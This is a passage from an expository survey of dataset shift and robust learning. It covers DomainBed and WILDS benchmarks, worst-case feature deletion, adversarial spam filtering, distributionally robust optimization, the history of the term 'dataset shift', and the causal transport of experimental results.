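By 2020, researchers had proposed many training methods for changed domains, but they had tested them on different datasets and chosen the settings in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A method trains on all but one domain and then classifies images from the one left out. The methods included DANN and invariant risk minimisation, which looks for relations that hold in every training domain, as causal ones should. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every method with equal care, none beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than about one percentage point on average.

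DomainBed tests a harder problem than DANN was designed for, because the learner gets no data from the target domain. DANN can then only make the training domains resemble each other, which may not help much on a new domain. DomainBed's result casts strong doubt on earlier claims of progress on unseen domains, but less doubt on adaptation with unlabelled target data.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled a more realistic benchmark, *WILDS*, from ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. The test data include tissue images from hospitals, wildlife photographs from cameras and Amazon reviews by customers that were not in the training data. Models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse under these shifts than on data similar to their training data, and existing methods for handling shift did not eliminate this difference.

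An extension of WILDS later the same year added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets, including data from the target domains, which made it a fairer test of domain adaptation. The researchers compared methods that match features, as DANN does, with methods that train on the model's own predictions for unlabelled cases or first learn general features from those cases. Most of these methods did no better than ordinary training on the labelled data, although some helped on particular datasets. Part of the difficulty is choosing each method's settings. The researchers used labelled cases from additional domains for this, but a company entering a new market may have no such labels. Source error is an unreliable guide because it can keep falling while the target error rises, as it did in the digit experiments.

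## Feature deletion at test time and worst-case training

Domain adaptation needs at least unlabelled data from the new domain. Developers who have none can decide which changes they want a model to withstand, then choose the model that does best under the worst of those changes. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) applied this idea to input features that disappear after training. The word "hurricane" might be a good sign of spam one month and absent from spam the next, and a camera in a face recognition system may lose a few pixels. A classifier that puts too much weight on one word or pixel will make many more mistakes when that word or pixel is missing.

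### A game against missing features

Suppose a linear classifier has a weight w_j for each feature x_j, and the label y is +1 or −1. The margin is the sum of the contributions y w_j x_j, and the classifier is right if the margin is positive. A support vector machine penalises any margin below 1 with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). Globerson and Roweis add an opponent who sees the weights and sets K features of each training case to zero, choosing the ones that do the most damage. The learner must

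minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + sᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the margin of case i, sᵢ is the sum of its K largest contributions, and C sets the balance between small weights and low loss.

For example, suppose a spam email contains three informative words, and K is 1. If they contribute 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 2. Deleting the first word leaves a margin of 0.5, so the worst-case loss is 0.5. If they contribute 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the margin is also 2, but the worst deletion leaves 1.3 and the worst-case loss is zero. The ordinary hinge loss is zero in both cases.

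A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, and there are over 10⁷⁹ ways to delete 50 of them. The opponent's choice is still easy, because it only requires sorting the contributions. The learner's problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. To solve it with standard software, Globerson and Roweis rewrite the opponent's maximum as a minimum:

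sᵢ = min (K z + Σⱼ vⱼ), subject to z + vⱼ ≥ y w_j x_j and vⱼ ≥ 0

The variable z acts as a threshold, and each vⱼ is the amount by which a contribution exceeds it. With contributions of 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and K = 2, a threshold of 0.3 gives 2 × 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.8, the sum of the two largest. Since the opponent's problem is now a minimisation like the learner's, the two combine into a single quadratic program.

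This program has roughly one variable for every feature of every training case, which is too many for a large collection of emails. Globerson and Roweis, with Teo and Smola, solved this problem in a chapter of the 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. Their algorithm approximates the worst-case loss from below with flat surfaces, adding one per round, and it needed at most a few hundred rounds. They found no efficient method for an opponent who must delete the same K features from every case, although that opponent is weaker.

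The chapter's title refers to covariate shift, but deletion can also change p(y|x). If most emails without the word "free" are legitimate in training, and spammers then stop using the word, an email without it becomes more likely to be spam than it was in training.

### Digits and spam

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits that are easy to confuse, such as 4 and 9, with only 50 training images per digit. They trained on intact images and then deleted up to 150 random pixels from each test image. The method's error rate rose with the number of missing pixels, but less than that of an ordinary support vector machine. With K = 50, the opponent erased the parts of an 8 that distinguish it from a 5.

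They chose K using 200 separate images with the same number of deleted pixels as the test images. They also tuned the support vector machine on these images, which made the comparison fair, but it meant they knew in advance how many pixels would be deleted at test time.

They then trained spam filters on 50 emails each. On a public dataset, their method beat the support vector machine even when they deleted nothing. They suggested that the data might have changed over time or that the support vector machine had overfitted the small sample. On emails from one author's own mailbox, their method did better with up to 20 words deleted. With more deletions, both filters did no better than declaring every email legitimate.

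The 2009 chapter reports a larger and more realistic test, with 4,000 training emails from one inbox and 7,500 test emails from three others. The inboxes differed naturally, and nobody deleted any words. The support vector machine classified 77.2% of the test emails correctly, while the deletion-trained filter, with K = 14, reached 86.6%, or about 700 fewer mistakes. This is an impressive gain for a method that trained on no emails from the test inboxes, though it comes from one dataset, and the researchers chose K on separate tuning data.

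Word deletion is only one way inboxes could differ. Teo and colleagues had also tried an opponent who multiplies features by any factor within a fixed range, which further improved results on the same spam data. The set of changes that Globerson and Roweis had started with was therefore not the best one to guard against.

### Spammers who respond to the filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had already treated spam filtering as a game, but with an opponent on a budget. They point out that methods for concept drift let the data change over time but don't let the change depend on the classifier, as it does when spammers change their emails in response to the filter.

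In the main experiments, a spammer gains 20 units when a spam email gets through and loses 1 unit for each word added. The filter is naive Bayes, which adds up evidence from individual words. The spammer finds the fewest added words that would get the email past the filter, and adds them if there are fewer than 20. The new filter accounts for this. If spammers would turn email x into email x′, it adds the probability of x among spam to that of x′. An email that looks barely legitimate, and would look like spam without a few of its words, therefore becomes suspicious.

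Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on messages to a linguistics mailing list, 481 of which were spam. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times the penalty for missing a spam message.

| Spammer's tactic | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by new filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
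| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter recovered almost all of the loss from added words, but Dalvi and colleagues gave it an unrealistic advantage by assuming that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer expects to face the old filter. They also simulated repeated rounds in which both sides adapt, and neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Words that spammers added in one round became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again and became useful two rounds later. The new filter still did better than naive Bayes in every round.

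Globerson and Roweis need no such model of costs, because they assume the opponent does as much damage as it can within the limit K. This assumption makes their filter safer against an unpredictable spammer, but more cautious than necessary against one whose messages must still sell something.

### Wald, Scarf and Huber

Choosing the option with the best worst case is much older than spam filtering. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald described statistics as a game against nature. In his account, a statistician who can't assign probabilities to the possible states of the world may choose the decision rule with the smallest maximum risk, known as the minimax rule.

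Herbert Scarf applied it in 1958 to a shop that must order stock before it knows the demand. Suppose the shop buys an item for £2 and sells it for £10, and unsold items are worthless. The owner knows only that demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. With cost c and price p, Scarf's rule is to order

mean + (standard deviation / 2) × (√((p − c)/c) − √(c/(p − c)))

unless the margin is too small to justify ordering anything. Here (p − c)/c is 4, so the order is 100 + 10 × (2 − 0.5) = 115.

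The worst distribution for this order has an 80% chance of demand for 90 items and a 20% chance of demand for 140. It has the right mean and standard deviation, and it gives an expected profit of £720. No other order does better under that distribution, so none can guarantee an expected profit above £720. An owner who assumed normally distributed demand would order about 117, so caution costs little here.

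In 1964, Peter Huber studied contaminated data, assuming that most measurements follow a normal distribution but that a small share could come from any other distribution. Even one extreme value can shift an average by any amount. Huber therefore minimised a loss that grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, which limits the influence of any single measurement.

### Distributionally robust optimization

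These problems have a common form. Distributionally robust optimization chooses the model f that achieves

min over f of max over Q in U of E_Q[L(y, f(x))]

where U, the uncertainty set, contains every distribution Q that the developers want to guard against. If U contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary training. For Scarf's shop, U contains all demand distributions with the given mean and variance. For Globerson and Roweis, it contains everything that an opponent can produce by deleting K features from each case. Writers commonly credit Scarf with pioneering the approach, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), while the term "distributional robustness" comes from robust statistics, Huber's field.

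Suppose 90% of a company's customers belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority. Model A has an average loss of 0.10 on the majority and 0.60 on the minority, and model B has 0.20 and 0.25.

| Minority share | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (training) | 0.150 | 0.205 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| 30% | 0.250 | 0.215 |
| 100% | 0.600 | 0.250 |

Model A is better on average in training, but model B is better once the minority's share exceeds about 22%. The minimax choice is A if U allows shares up to 20%, and B if it allows shares up to 30%.

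Researchers have defined U in several ways. Moment sets, like Scarf's, restrict moments such as the mean and variance. Delage and Ye (2010) allowed for errors in the estimated mean and covariance, and showed how to solve a broad class of these problems efficiently. But even if the analyst knows the moments exactly, a moment set contains many very different distributions, including the two-valued demand distribution in Scarf's example.

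A divergence ball instead contains all distributions within a chosen radius of the training data. At a radius of zero, it contains only the training data. Ben-Tal and colleagues studied these sets in 2013. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) cites a result from that year that linear problems remain tractable for most divergences.

With a divergence ball, the opponent in effect chooses the importance weights. Let w be the factor by which the opponent multiplies the probability of each training case. These factors must average 1, and suppose the average of (w − 1)² can be at most ρ. Then

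E[wL] = E[L] + E[(w − 1)(L − E[L])] ≤ E[L] + √(ρ Var(L))

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If ρ is small, the opponent can reach this limit by giving cases weights that rise in a straight line with their loss. Guarding against a small ball therefore means minimising the average loss plus a penalty that grows with its variance.

In the example, suppose the opponent must give everyone in a group the same weight. The standard deviation of the loss between groups is 0.15 for model A and 0.015 for model B. The penalised losses are 0.15 + 0.15√ρ for A and 0.205 + 0.015√ρ for B, so B is better when ρ exceeds about 0.17. At that radius, the opponent can raise the minority's share to 22%, which agrees with the table.

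*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) uses a Wasserstein ball around the sample instead of a divergence ball, because common divergences only let the opponent reweight values that already occur in the sample. An image with missing pixels is a new input, so the opponent could not use it. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so a Wasserstein ball also allows inputs close to those in the sample.

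### Less confidence where training data are sparse

Developers who do have unlabelled deployment data only need to guard against the unknown labels. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, Liu and Ziebart (2014) therefore take the deployment inputs as known and let the opponent choose any p(y|x) that reproduces certain averages in the training data, such as the average of each input within each class. They choose the classifier's probabilities to minimise the worst-case log loss in deployment.

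With two classes, the solution has the form

log-odds at x = [p_train(x) / p_deploy(x)] × g(x)

where g(x) is a weighted sum of features, as in logistic regression. The ratio in brackets is the inverse of the importance weight. If g(x) is 2 and the two densities are equal, the classifier gives the likelier class a probability of 88%. If the training density is a tenth of the deployment density, the probability falls to 55%, and if there are no training data at x, it is 50%. Importance weighting can't handle that last case.

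Liu and Ziebart tested this on four public datasets, drawing a biased training sample and an unbiased test sample 50 times for each. On their measure of loss, a classifier that always answers 50% scores 1, and lower is better. Their robust method scored significantly below 1 on all four datasets. Ordinary and importance-weighted logistic regression scored significantly above 1 on three of them, because they made confident predictions where they had little data. On the fourth, Nursery, patterns in the training sample also held in the test sample, and both forms of logistic regression beat the robust method.

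Importance weighting is a special case of their method, in which the analyst assumes that the reweighted training averages also hold in deployment. An analyst with good reason to believe this can therefore make the classifier more confident. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) extended the method to other losses.

### Too much caution, or the wrong kind

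Robust methods can give up accuracy to guard against changes that never happen. If the minority's share in the earlier example stays at 10%, choosing model B raises the average loss by more than a third. Liu and Ziebart's classifier can also become too cautious when many inputs change slightly. In the earlier example with 20 slightly shifted inputs, the training density at a typical deployment case is about 8% of the deployment density, so the classifier lowers a prediction of 88% to 54%.

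Globerson and colleagues accept that their opponent may be too strong, but reply that developers can choose K by validation, and will get K = 0 if guarding against deletion doesn't help. This is a good answer if the validation data resemble the deployment data. But validation data drawn from the training distribution contain no deletions, so developers may choose too small a K.

The choice of U can also look arbitrary. Treating a divergence ball as a statistical confidence region lets the amount of data determine its radius, but this only protects against sampling error. With 10,000 customers, a 95% confidence interval for the minority's share in the training distribution runs from about 9.4% to 10.6%. Model A is better throughout that range, but the share could be 30% in another city.

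The set therefore has to come from knowledge of what could change, such as how many pixels a camera tends to lose or how the customer mix varies between cities. In the closing discussion of the 2009 book, Amos Storkey calls "knowing precisely what shifts are possible" the problem of dataset shift. Stating the set at least lets someone who knows the cameras or the customers see the assumption and object to it.

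### Robustness across groups

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) found a more surprising problem in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* When the loss is simply 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, guarding against a divergence ball doesn't change which classifier is best. The opponent can only move probability from correctly classified cases to errors. A classifier with error rate e then has a worst-case error rate of

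e + √(ρ e(1 − e))

up to a maximum of 100%. This never falls as e rises, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case one.

Suppose the losses of models A and B are error rates, so A is wrong for 15% of customers overall and B for 20.5%. With ρ = 0.1, their worst-case error rates are 26% and 33%. A has the lower worst-case error rate at any radius until both reach 100%, even though B is far better for the minority. This is because the opponent can pick out individual errors in either group, whereas a change in the customer mix affects everyone in a group. Hu and colleagues concluded that the uncertainty set needs more structure, and proposed an opponent who reweights whole groups.

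Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) applied group-based training to deep networks, minimising the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. One of their tasks was to tell waterbirds from land birds in pictures where most waterbirds appeared against water. An ordinary network can rely on the background and do well on average while often misclassifying waterbirds on land.

Group-based training alone did little to fix this. A large network can fit every training picture, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves little to reduce in the worst one. Importance weights lose their effect in deep networks for a similar reason. Sagawa and colleagues found that group-based training worked when they combined it with a strong penalty on large network weights or stopped training early. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on their image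 and language tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

The guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups in the training data. In DomainBed, the comparison of methods on unseen image domains, group-based training had no clear advantage over ordinary training. The developers also need to know which groups matter and have enough examples of each. If the company's records don't show who belongs to the minority, all its customers form a single group, and group-based training selects model A.

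## The 2006 workshop and 2009 book that named dataset shift

By 2006, economists, statisticians and machine learning researchers had studied changed data for decades without agreeing on what to call it. Two papers at that year's NIPS, a major machine learning conference, used different names for training and test data that come from different distributions. Huang and colleagues wrote that researchers commonly call this "sample selection bias". Sugiyama and Storkey (2006), in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, called it "covariate shift".

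On 9 December 2006, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama, Schwaighofer and Lawrence held a NIPS workshop titled *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions* in Whistler, Canada. In their announcement, they described only covariate shift, and asked when it helps to account for the difference in inputs and how best to do so. Amos Storkey and Alex Smola were among the speakers, and Peltonen and Kaski (2006) contributed a paper on training sets that only partly match the test distribution. An attendee wrote in a blog post, *Learning when test and train inputs have different distributions* (2007), that the topic was "really just a different name" for domain adaptation, and that statisticians had long worked on the problem, for example in insurance, where a company has claims records only for people it chose to insure.

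The European conference ECML-PKDD also held a relevant workshop that year, for a competition called the Discovery Challenge. Globerson and colleagues later tested their deletion-trained filter on the competition's spam data.

The four NIPS organisers then edited *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). Most of its 22 contributors had spoken at or attended the workshop. The book has two introductory chapters, three on theory, five on algorithms and a closing set of comments. All five algorithm chapters deal with covariate shift, despite the book's broader title.

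In the preface, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues name three recurrent themes:

- whether shift leaves a model unaffected if the model is rich enough or contains the true rule
- whether there are features that make training and deployment inputs look alike but still predict the output
- whether reweighted forms of likelihood and cross-validation can cope with covariate shift

Matthias Hein's chapter goes beyond covariate shift and works out when selection that depends on both inputs and outputs changes the best classification. In the earlier example of 100 identical loan applications, the officer accepted 56% of the applicants who would repay and 32% of those who would default, so the odds of repayment in the lender's records are 1.75 times the true odds. The records would make the wrong outcome look more likely only if the repayment rate in them were between 50% and 64%. It is 84%, so "will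 repay" is still the best guess. But a lender setting interest rates needs the probability of repayment, which the records overstate.

### Storkey's six kinds of shift

Storkey's opening chapter sorts shifts by their causes. A model of p(y|x) can predict y well regardless of whether x causes y or y causes x, but the direction matters once the data distribution changes. Storkey therefore draws a diagram for each kind of shift, with arrows from causes to effects, and darkens the part that changes.

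| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | How common each input is | A smoking ban changes people's habits |
| Prior probability shift | How common each output is | Spam makes up more of the email |
| Sample selection bias | Which cases enter the data, depending on the output | A roadside observer sees too many fast cars |
| Imbalanced data | The same, but by design | An analyst discards most cases of the common class |
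| Domain shift | How the inputs are measured | Inflation changes what an income is worth |
| Source component shift | The mix of sources behind the data | A retailer buys more from one factory |

If half the cars on a road travel at 60 km/h and half at 90, the faster ones pass the roadside observer 1.5 times as often. The observer therefore records an average speed of 78 km/h instead of 75.

With imbalanced data, the analyst creates the shift on purpose, often to save computation. If 1% of loans default, she might discard repaid loans until defaults make up half the training data. The classifier's probabilities of default are then too high, and she should correct them using the known class weights. Storkey notes that analysts often skip this step, sometimes because the results look better without it. But a 50% probability in the balanced data corresponds to 1% in reality, so predicting default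 above that point makes sense only if missing a default costs about 99 times as much as a false alarm.

In domain shift, an ideal measurement x₀ determines the output y, but the data contain only x = F(x₀). The diagram has arrows from x₀ to both y and x, and only the map F changes. One of Storkey's examples is gamma correction in cameras, which raises each pixel's brightness to some power. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and photographs of similar scenes have a median of 0.5 with an old camera and 0.25 with a new one. Taking the square root of the new camera's values puts them on the old scale without requiring labels. But if the new median were lower because the scenes were darker, the same correction would distort the photographs.

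Storkey writes that source component shift may be the most common kind. The source of the data influences both x and y, and the proportions of the sources change. Suppose a retailer predicts which parts will fail from measurements that don't reveal where a part was made. One factory's parts fail 2% of the time and another's 10%. If the first factory's share of the supply falls from 80% to 40%, the failure rate among parts with identical measurements rises from 3.6% to 6.8%, although neither factory has changed. If the retailer recorded the factory as an input, this would be ordinary covariate shift.

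Storkey calls this version mixture component shift. In mixing component shift, each observation, such as the failure rate of a mixed shipment, is an average over several sources. In factor component shift, several influences act on every case, and their relative strengths change.

Storkey also describes a method for training data that comes from two sources, only one of which occurs in deployment. It estimates the probability that each training case came from the relevant source, then divides the assumed noise variance by that probability. A case with a 10% probability gets ten times the noise variance, so it has little influence on the fit. Unlike importance weighting, the method uses the training outputs as well as the inputs to judge which cases are relevant, so the two sources can relate inputs to outputs differently. Storkey warns that it may do worse than an ordinary model if no shift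 has occurred.

### Corfield and the colour of emeralds

The philosopher David Corfield connects dataset shift to the problem of induction, which is the problem of what justifies extending a pattern beyond the cases we have seen. In 1955, Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before some time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed before t is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that any emerald first observed after t will be blue.

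Goodman answered that "green" is established in our language because past predictions using it succeeded. Corfield relies more on our knowledge of minerals and optics, which gives us no reason to think an emerald's colour depends on when someone first sees it.

If time counts as an input, every prediction about the future involves covariate shift. We normally leave time out because we believe it doesn't matter. Similarly, if the top-left pixel is dark in 80% of training digits and 20% of deployment digits, we can ignore it because we know it has nothing to do with which digit someone wrote. Matching the training and deployment distributions can't replace this knowledge. As Corfield points out, a mapping that sends every input to the same point makes the two distributions identical but leaves nothing to predict from.

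Corfield also thought that frequentists had been more inventive than Bayesians in building background knowledge into algorithms. His examples include structural correspondence learning and training for robustness to deleted features. He suspected that having to express everything as probability distributions might hold Bayesians back, but he saw little evidence that they couldn't eventually express these ideas in that form.

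### Where the contributors disagreed

Five contributors wrote the closing comments without seeing each other's, and they disagree about how useful importance weighting is. Sugiyama calls the weights "indispensable" for choosing between models under covariate shift, whereas Gretton repeats his chapter's finding that they help mainly when the model is simpler than the data would justify. He adds that analysts may reasonably choose such a model because it is easier to interpret or safer with a small sample.

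Shimodaira says he made up the term "covariate shift" for the title of his 2000 paper, and judged it a failure after a professor at a workshop asked why it was called that. He later moved to other research, partly because he lacked a good application. He thinks that for selection bias in general, analysts may have to give up unbiased estimates and instead study how sensitive their conclusions are to departures from random sampling.

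Storkey questions the standard problem, in which the learner has one labelled training set and one unlabelled deployment set. He thinks general, automated methods will be hard to develop because there is so little information about how the two sets are related. He puts more hope in obtaining a few deployment labels, or in using several training sets that show what kinds of change occur.

Ben-David calls the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless it comes with a restriction on the possible rules. In realistic problems, the two datasets share almost no exact inputs, so some fixed rule fits whatever labels appear, as with the odd- and even-numbered points in the first section. This is another form of Goodman's riddle, in which "grue before and after t" is also a fixed rule that the observed emeralds can't exclude.

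Ben-David also says that asymptotic theory, which describes what happens with unlimited data, has very little significance for real learning tasks. This objection would apply to the proof that kernel mean matching recovers the true weights. It applies less to the methods themselves, since Shimodaira's weighted line worked well with only 100 training cases.

### Subjects at the edge of the book

Data streams barely appear in the book. Its index has no entry for concept drift. Its references include a 2004 paper on detecting change in streams that Ben-David co-wrote, but none of the papers on STAGGER, FLORA or DDM. With just one training set and one deployment set, the question of when to forget old data doesn't arise. Novelty detection has a single index entry, in the chapter that relates kernel mean matching to the one-class support vector machine.

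The book gives econometrics more attention. Storkey summarises Heckman's correction, and Hein draws on the economist Charles Manski's work on what one can infer without assuming how selection works. But the chapters on algorithms assume that p(y|x) stays the same, which rules out the selection on unmeasured causes that Heckman's method was designed for.

### Reconciling the names

The book gave the field a name, but researchers' terms remained inconsistent. In a 2012 review, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found papers that called the general problem "changing environments", "contrast mining", "fracture points" or "concept drift". Definitions of "covariate shift" also contradicted each other. Most required p(y|x) to stay the same, but one, by Cieslak and Chawla, required it to change. Chawla also co-wrote the 2012 review, which defined covariate shift as requiring p(y|x) to stay the same.

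The review recommends "dataset shift" as the general term. It defines the specific kinds of shift by whether the inputs cause the output, as in its example of credit card fraud, or the output causes the inputs, as when a disease causes the symptoms used to diagnose it.

| Name | If x causes y | If y causes x |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) changes, p(y\|x) does not | – |
| Prior probability shift | – | p(y) changes, p(x\|y) does not |
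| Concept shift | p(y\|x) changes, p(x) does not | p(x\|y) changes, p(y) does not |
| Other shifts | Both change | Both change |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider the shifts in the last row rare and currently impossible to solve. This is hard to reconcile with Storkey's chapter. A change of camera or suppliers can alter both p(x) and p(y|x), yet Storkey describes methods for both kinds of change and thinks the kind involving suppliers may be the most common type of shift.

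The referral centre in the clinic example also belongs in the last row. Age affects illness and not the reverse, the share of old patients doubles, and the risk for young patients rises from 5% to 37%. But an analyst who knows that referral depends only on illness can still calculate that 55% of the patients are ill. Analysts can sometimes handle a change in both factors if they know of something else that stayed the same.

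The review renamed concept drift "concept shift" for consistency, but data-stream researchers kept the older term. "Drift" usually refers to change over time, while "shift" can also describe a difference between two hospitals. Some writers use either term for any change in p(y|x). That would include a pneumonia outbreak, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues class as prior probability shift. When x causes y, their definition of concept shift also requires p(x) to stay the same. This excludes many real streams, such as the electricity data, where habits and seasons change the inputs too.

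### Small gains and changing populations

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that simple classifiers typically do almost as well as sophisticated ones, and that the difference may be outweighed by other uncertainties, such as population drift, in which future cases differ from those used to compare the classifiers. Friedman (2006), in a published reply titled *Comment*, agreed that researchers often oversell new methods, but said that they can still be important progress.

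Hand answered in his *Rejoinder* that where distributions change rapidly, he would not put much trust even in a tenfold reduction in the error rate, from 0.001 to 0.0001. A hypothetical example shows why. On 100,000 cases, those rates mean 100 errors and 10. If 1% of the cases are now of a new kind that both classifiers get wrong half the time, the totals become about 600 and 510, so the better classifier makes about 15% fewer errors instead of 90% fewer.

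However, this assumes that the change affects both classifiers equally. If one is less affected, the choice can matter a great deal, as it did when the deletion-trained spam filter was used on emails from new inboxes. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised in "Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress"*, supports Hand's case for simple rules but describes an exception, a way to compare classifiers when class proportions and error costs are unknown. For example, a classifier that makes fewer errors within each class is better whatever the proportions are, provided each class still looks the same.

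### Name That Dataset

Computer vision researchers called the problem "dataset bias". In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of twelve popular image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and was still improving as they added training data. Some collections differ in subject matter, but the classifier also did well when given only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, identifying the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

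They then trained detectors and classifiers for cars and people on each of six collections and tested each one on all six. The scores below are average precision, which is 100% if a system ranks every picture of the object above every other picture. In the classification tests, random ranking would score about 5%.

| Task | Tested on the same collection | Tested on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying cars | 53.4% | 27.5% |
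| Detecting cars | 72.4% | 44.8% |
| Classifying people | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| Detecting people | 71.1% | 45.6% |

Both columns give each test collection equal weight, so differences in difficulty between collections don't explain the overall drop. Those differences can, however, make the results for a single training collection misleading. A person classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 33.9% elsewhere, largely because it did well on two easy collections.

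Torralba and Efros point out that a drop as large as the one for classifying cars would make the winner of a leading competition one of its worst entries. Hand had the same concern, but here the population had not drifted. Most of the collections came from the internet, and their creators were all trying to represent the same visual world.

Torralba and Efros suggest several likely causes. Collectors prefer certain scenes, photographers favour certain angles, and people label similar objects differently. The pictures without the object also differ between collections. Torralba and Efros tested this cause separately by keeping each detector's training data the same but drawing the negative test examples from all six collections. Scores fell by about 20% on three of them, which suggests that the detectors were misclassifying unfamiliar objects as the ones they were trained to find.

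## Moving a causal result from one population to another

Experimenters also need their results to hold beyond the people they studied. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the example of a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect on people of each age. New York officials want to know what the treatment would do in their city, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial.

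Pearl and Bareinboim write do(x) when an experimenter sets the treatment to x, as opposed to observing who chooses it. If z is age and an asterisk marks New York, the natural estimate is

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P\*(z)

where the sum runs over all ages. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among the young and 20 among the old. In Los Angeles, where 30% of people are old, the overall effect is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 points. In New York, where 60% are old, it is 16.

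Demographers have used this kind of reweighting for a century, under the name "standardisation". Pearl and Bareinboim wanted to know when it is valid.

### Threats and licences

Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, distinguished internal from external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment itself. External validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect generalises to, a question they considered "never completely answerable".

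Campbell and Stanley listed ways that generalizing from an experiment could go wrong. For example, researchers might give an audience a 100-question test on anti-Semitism and then show an anti-prejudice film. The test could alert viewers to a message that an ordinary audience would miss. People may also behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. Campbell and Stanley recommended making experiments as similar to the conditions of application as internal validity allows. They praised a study in which 74 teachers rolled a die to decide which students would get written comments on their tests. The comments improved later results, and as far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 students knew about the experiment.

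This is good advice for designing a trial, but it doesn't help someone who has a finished trial and a city whose population is known to be older. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that such work lists "threats" but rarely states the assumptions that would justify a transfer. They suspect that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because an explicit assumption invites criticism.

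### Selection diagrams

Like Storkey's diagrams, a causal diagram has arrows from causes to effects. Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagram adds a square node for each mechanism that may differ between the two populations. An arrow runs from each square to the variable its mechanism determines. In the example, age affects both recovery and who seeks treatment, and treatment affects recovery. A square points to age because the cities' age mixes differ. No square points to recovery because the analyst assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

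To check the formula, the analyst deletes all arrows into the treatment, since randomisation removes those influences. The formula holds if the treatment doesn't affect any variable in z and z blocks every remaining path from a square to the outcome. Here the only such path runs through age, so adjusting for age is enough. If New Yorkers were also quicker to seek treatment, a second square would point to treatment, but the analyst could ignore it because that arrow is deleted.

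Now suppose that neither city recorded age, only language proficiency, which is more common among the old but affects neither treatment nor recovery. In Los Angeles, 80% of old people and 20% of young people are proficient, or 38% overall. In New York, 56% are proficient. There are at least two possible explanations:

- New York has the same age mix as Los Angeles, but 46% of its young people are proficient. The effect is then 13 points, as in the trial, with no reweighting.
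- New York has the same proficiency rates at each age, but 60% of its people are old. The effect is then 16 points.

Reweighting by proficiency gives about 14 points, which is wrong in both cases because a proficient New Yorker and a proficient Angeleno are not equally likely to be old. As with the clinic's second site, we can't tell from the available data which of the two answers is right.

The formula also changes if z lies between the treatment and the outcome. The correct weights are then P\*(z|x), the distribution of z among people in the new population who receive the treatment. Suppose a drug works partly by lowering cholesterol. Among treated patients in a trial, 5% of those who end up with low cholesterol develop heart disease, and 15% of those with high cholesterol do. In a new population, half the people who take the drug end up with low cholesterol. If the populations differ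 only in how cholesterol responds to the drug, and nothing affects both cholesterol and who takes the drug, the expected rate under treatment is 10%. If 30% of the whole new population had low cholesterol, the first formula would wrongly give 12%.

### When no formula exists

Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Transportability of Causal Effects*, give an algorithm that takes any selection diagram and looks for a formula combining the trial with observations from the target population. They prove that any formula it returns is correct, and that if it fails, no such formula exists and the diagram contains a structure they call an s-hedge.

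"No formula exists" means that two models can fit the diagram and all the data but disagree about the effect. In the simplest case, a hidden trait influences both treatment and recovery, and a square points to recovery. Suppose half the people in each city have the trait, and when free to choose, exactly those people take the drug. In Los Angeles, people recover if they have the trait or take the drug, but not both, so the trial finds a 50% recovery rate with or without the drug. In New York, where people choose for themselves, everyone recovers. This could be because New Yorkers recover only when they have both the trait and the drug or neither, or because they always recover. If everyone in New York took the drug, half would recover under the first explanation and all would under the second.

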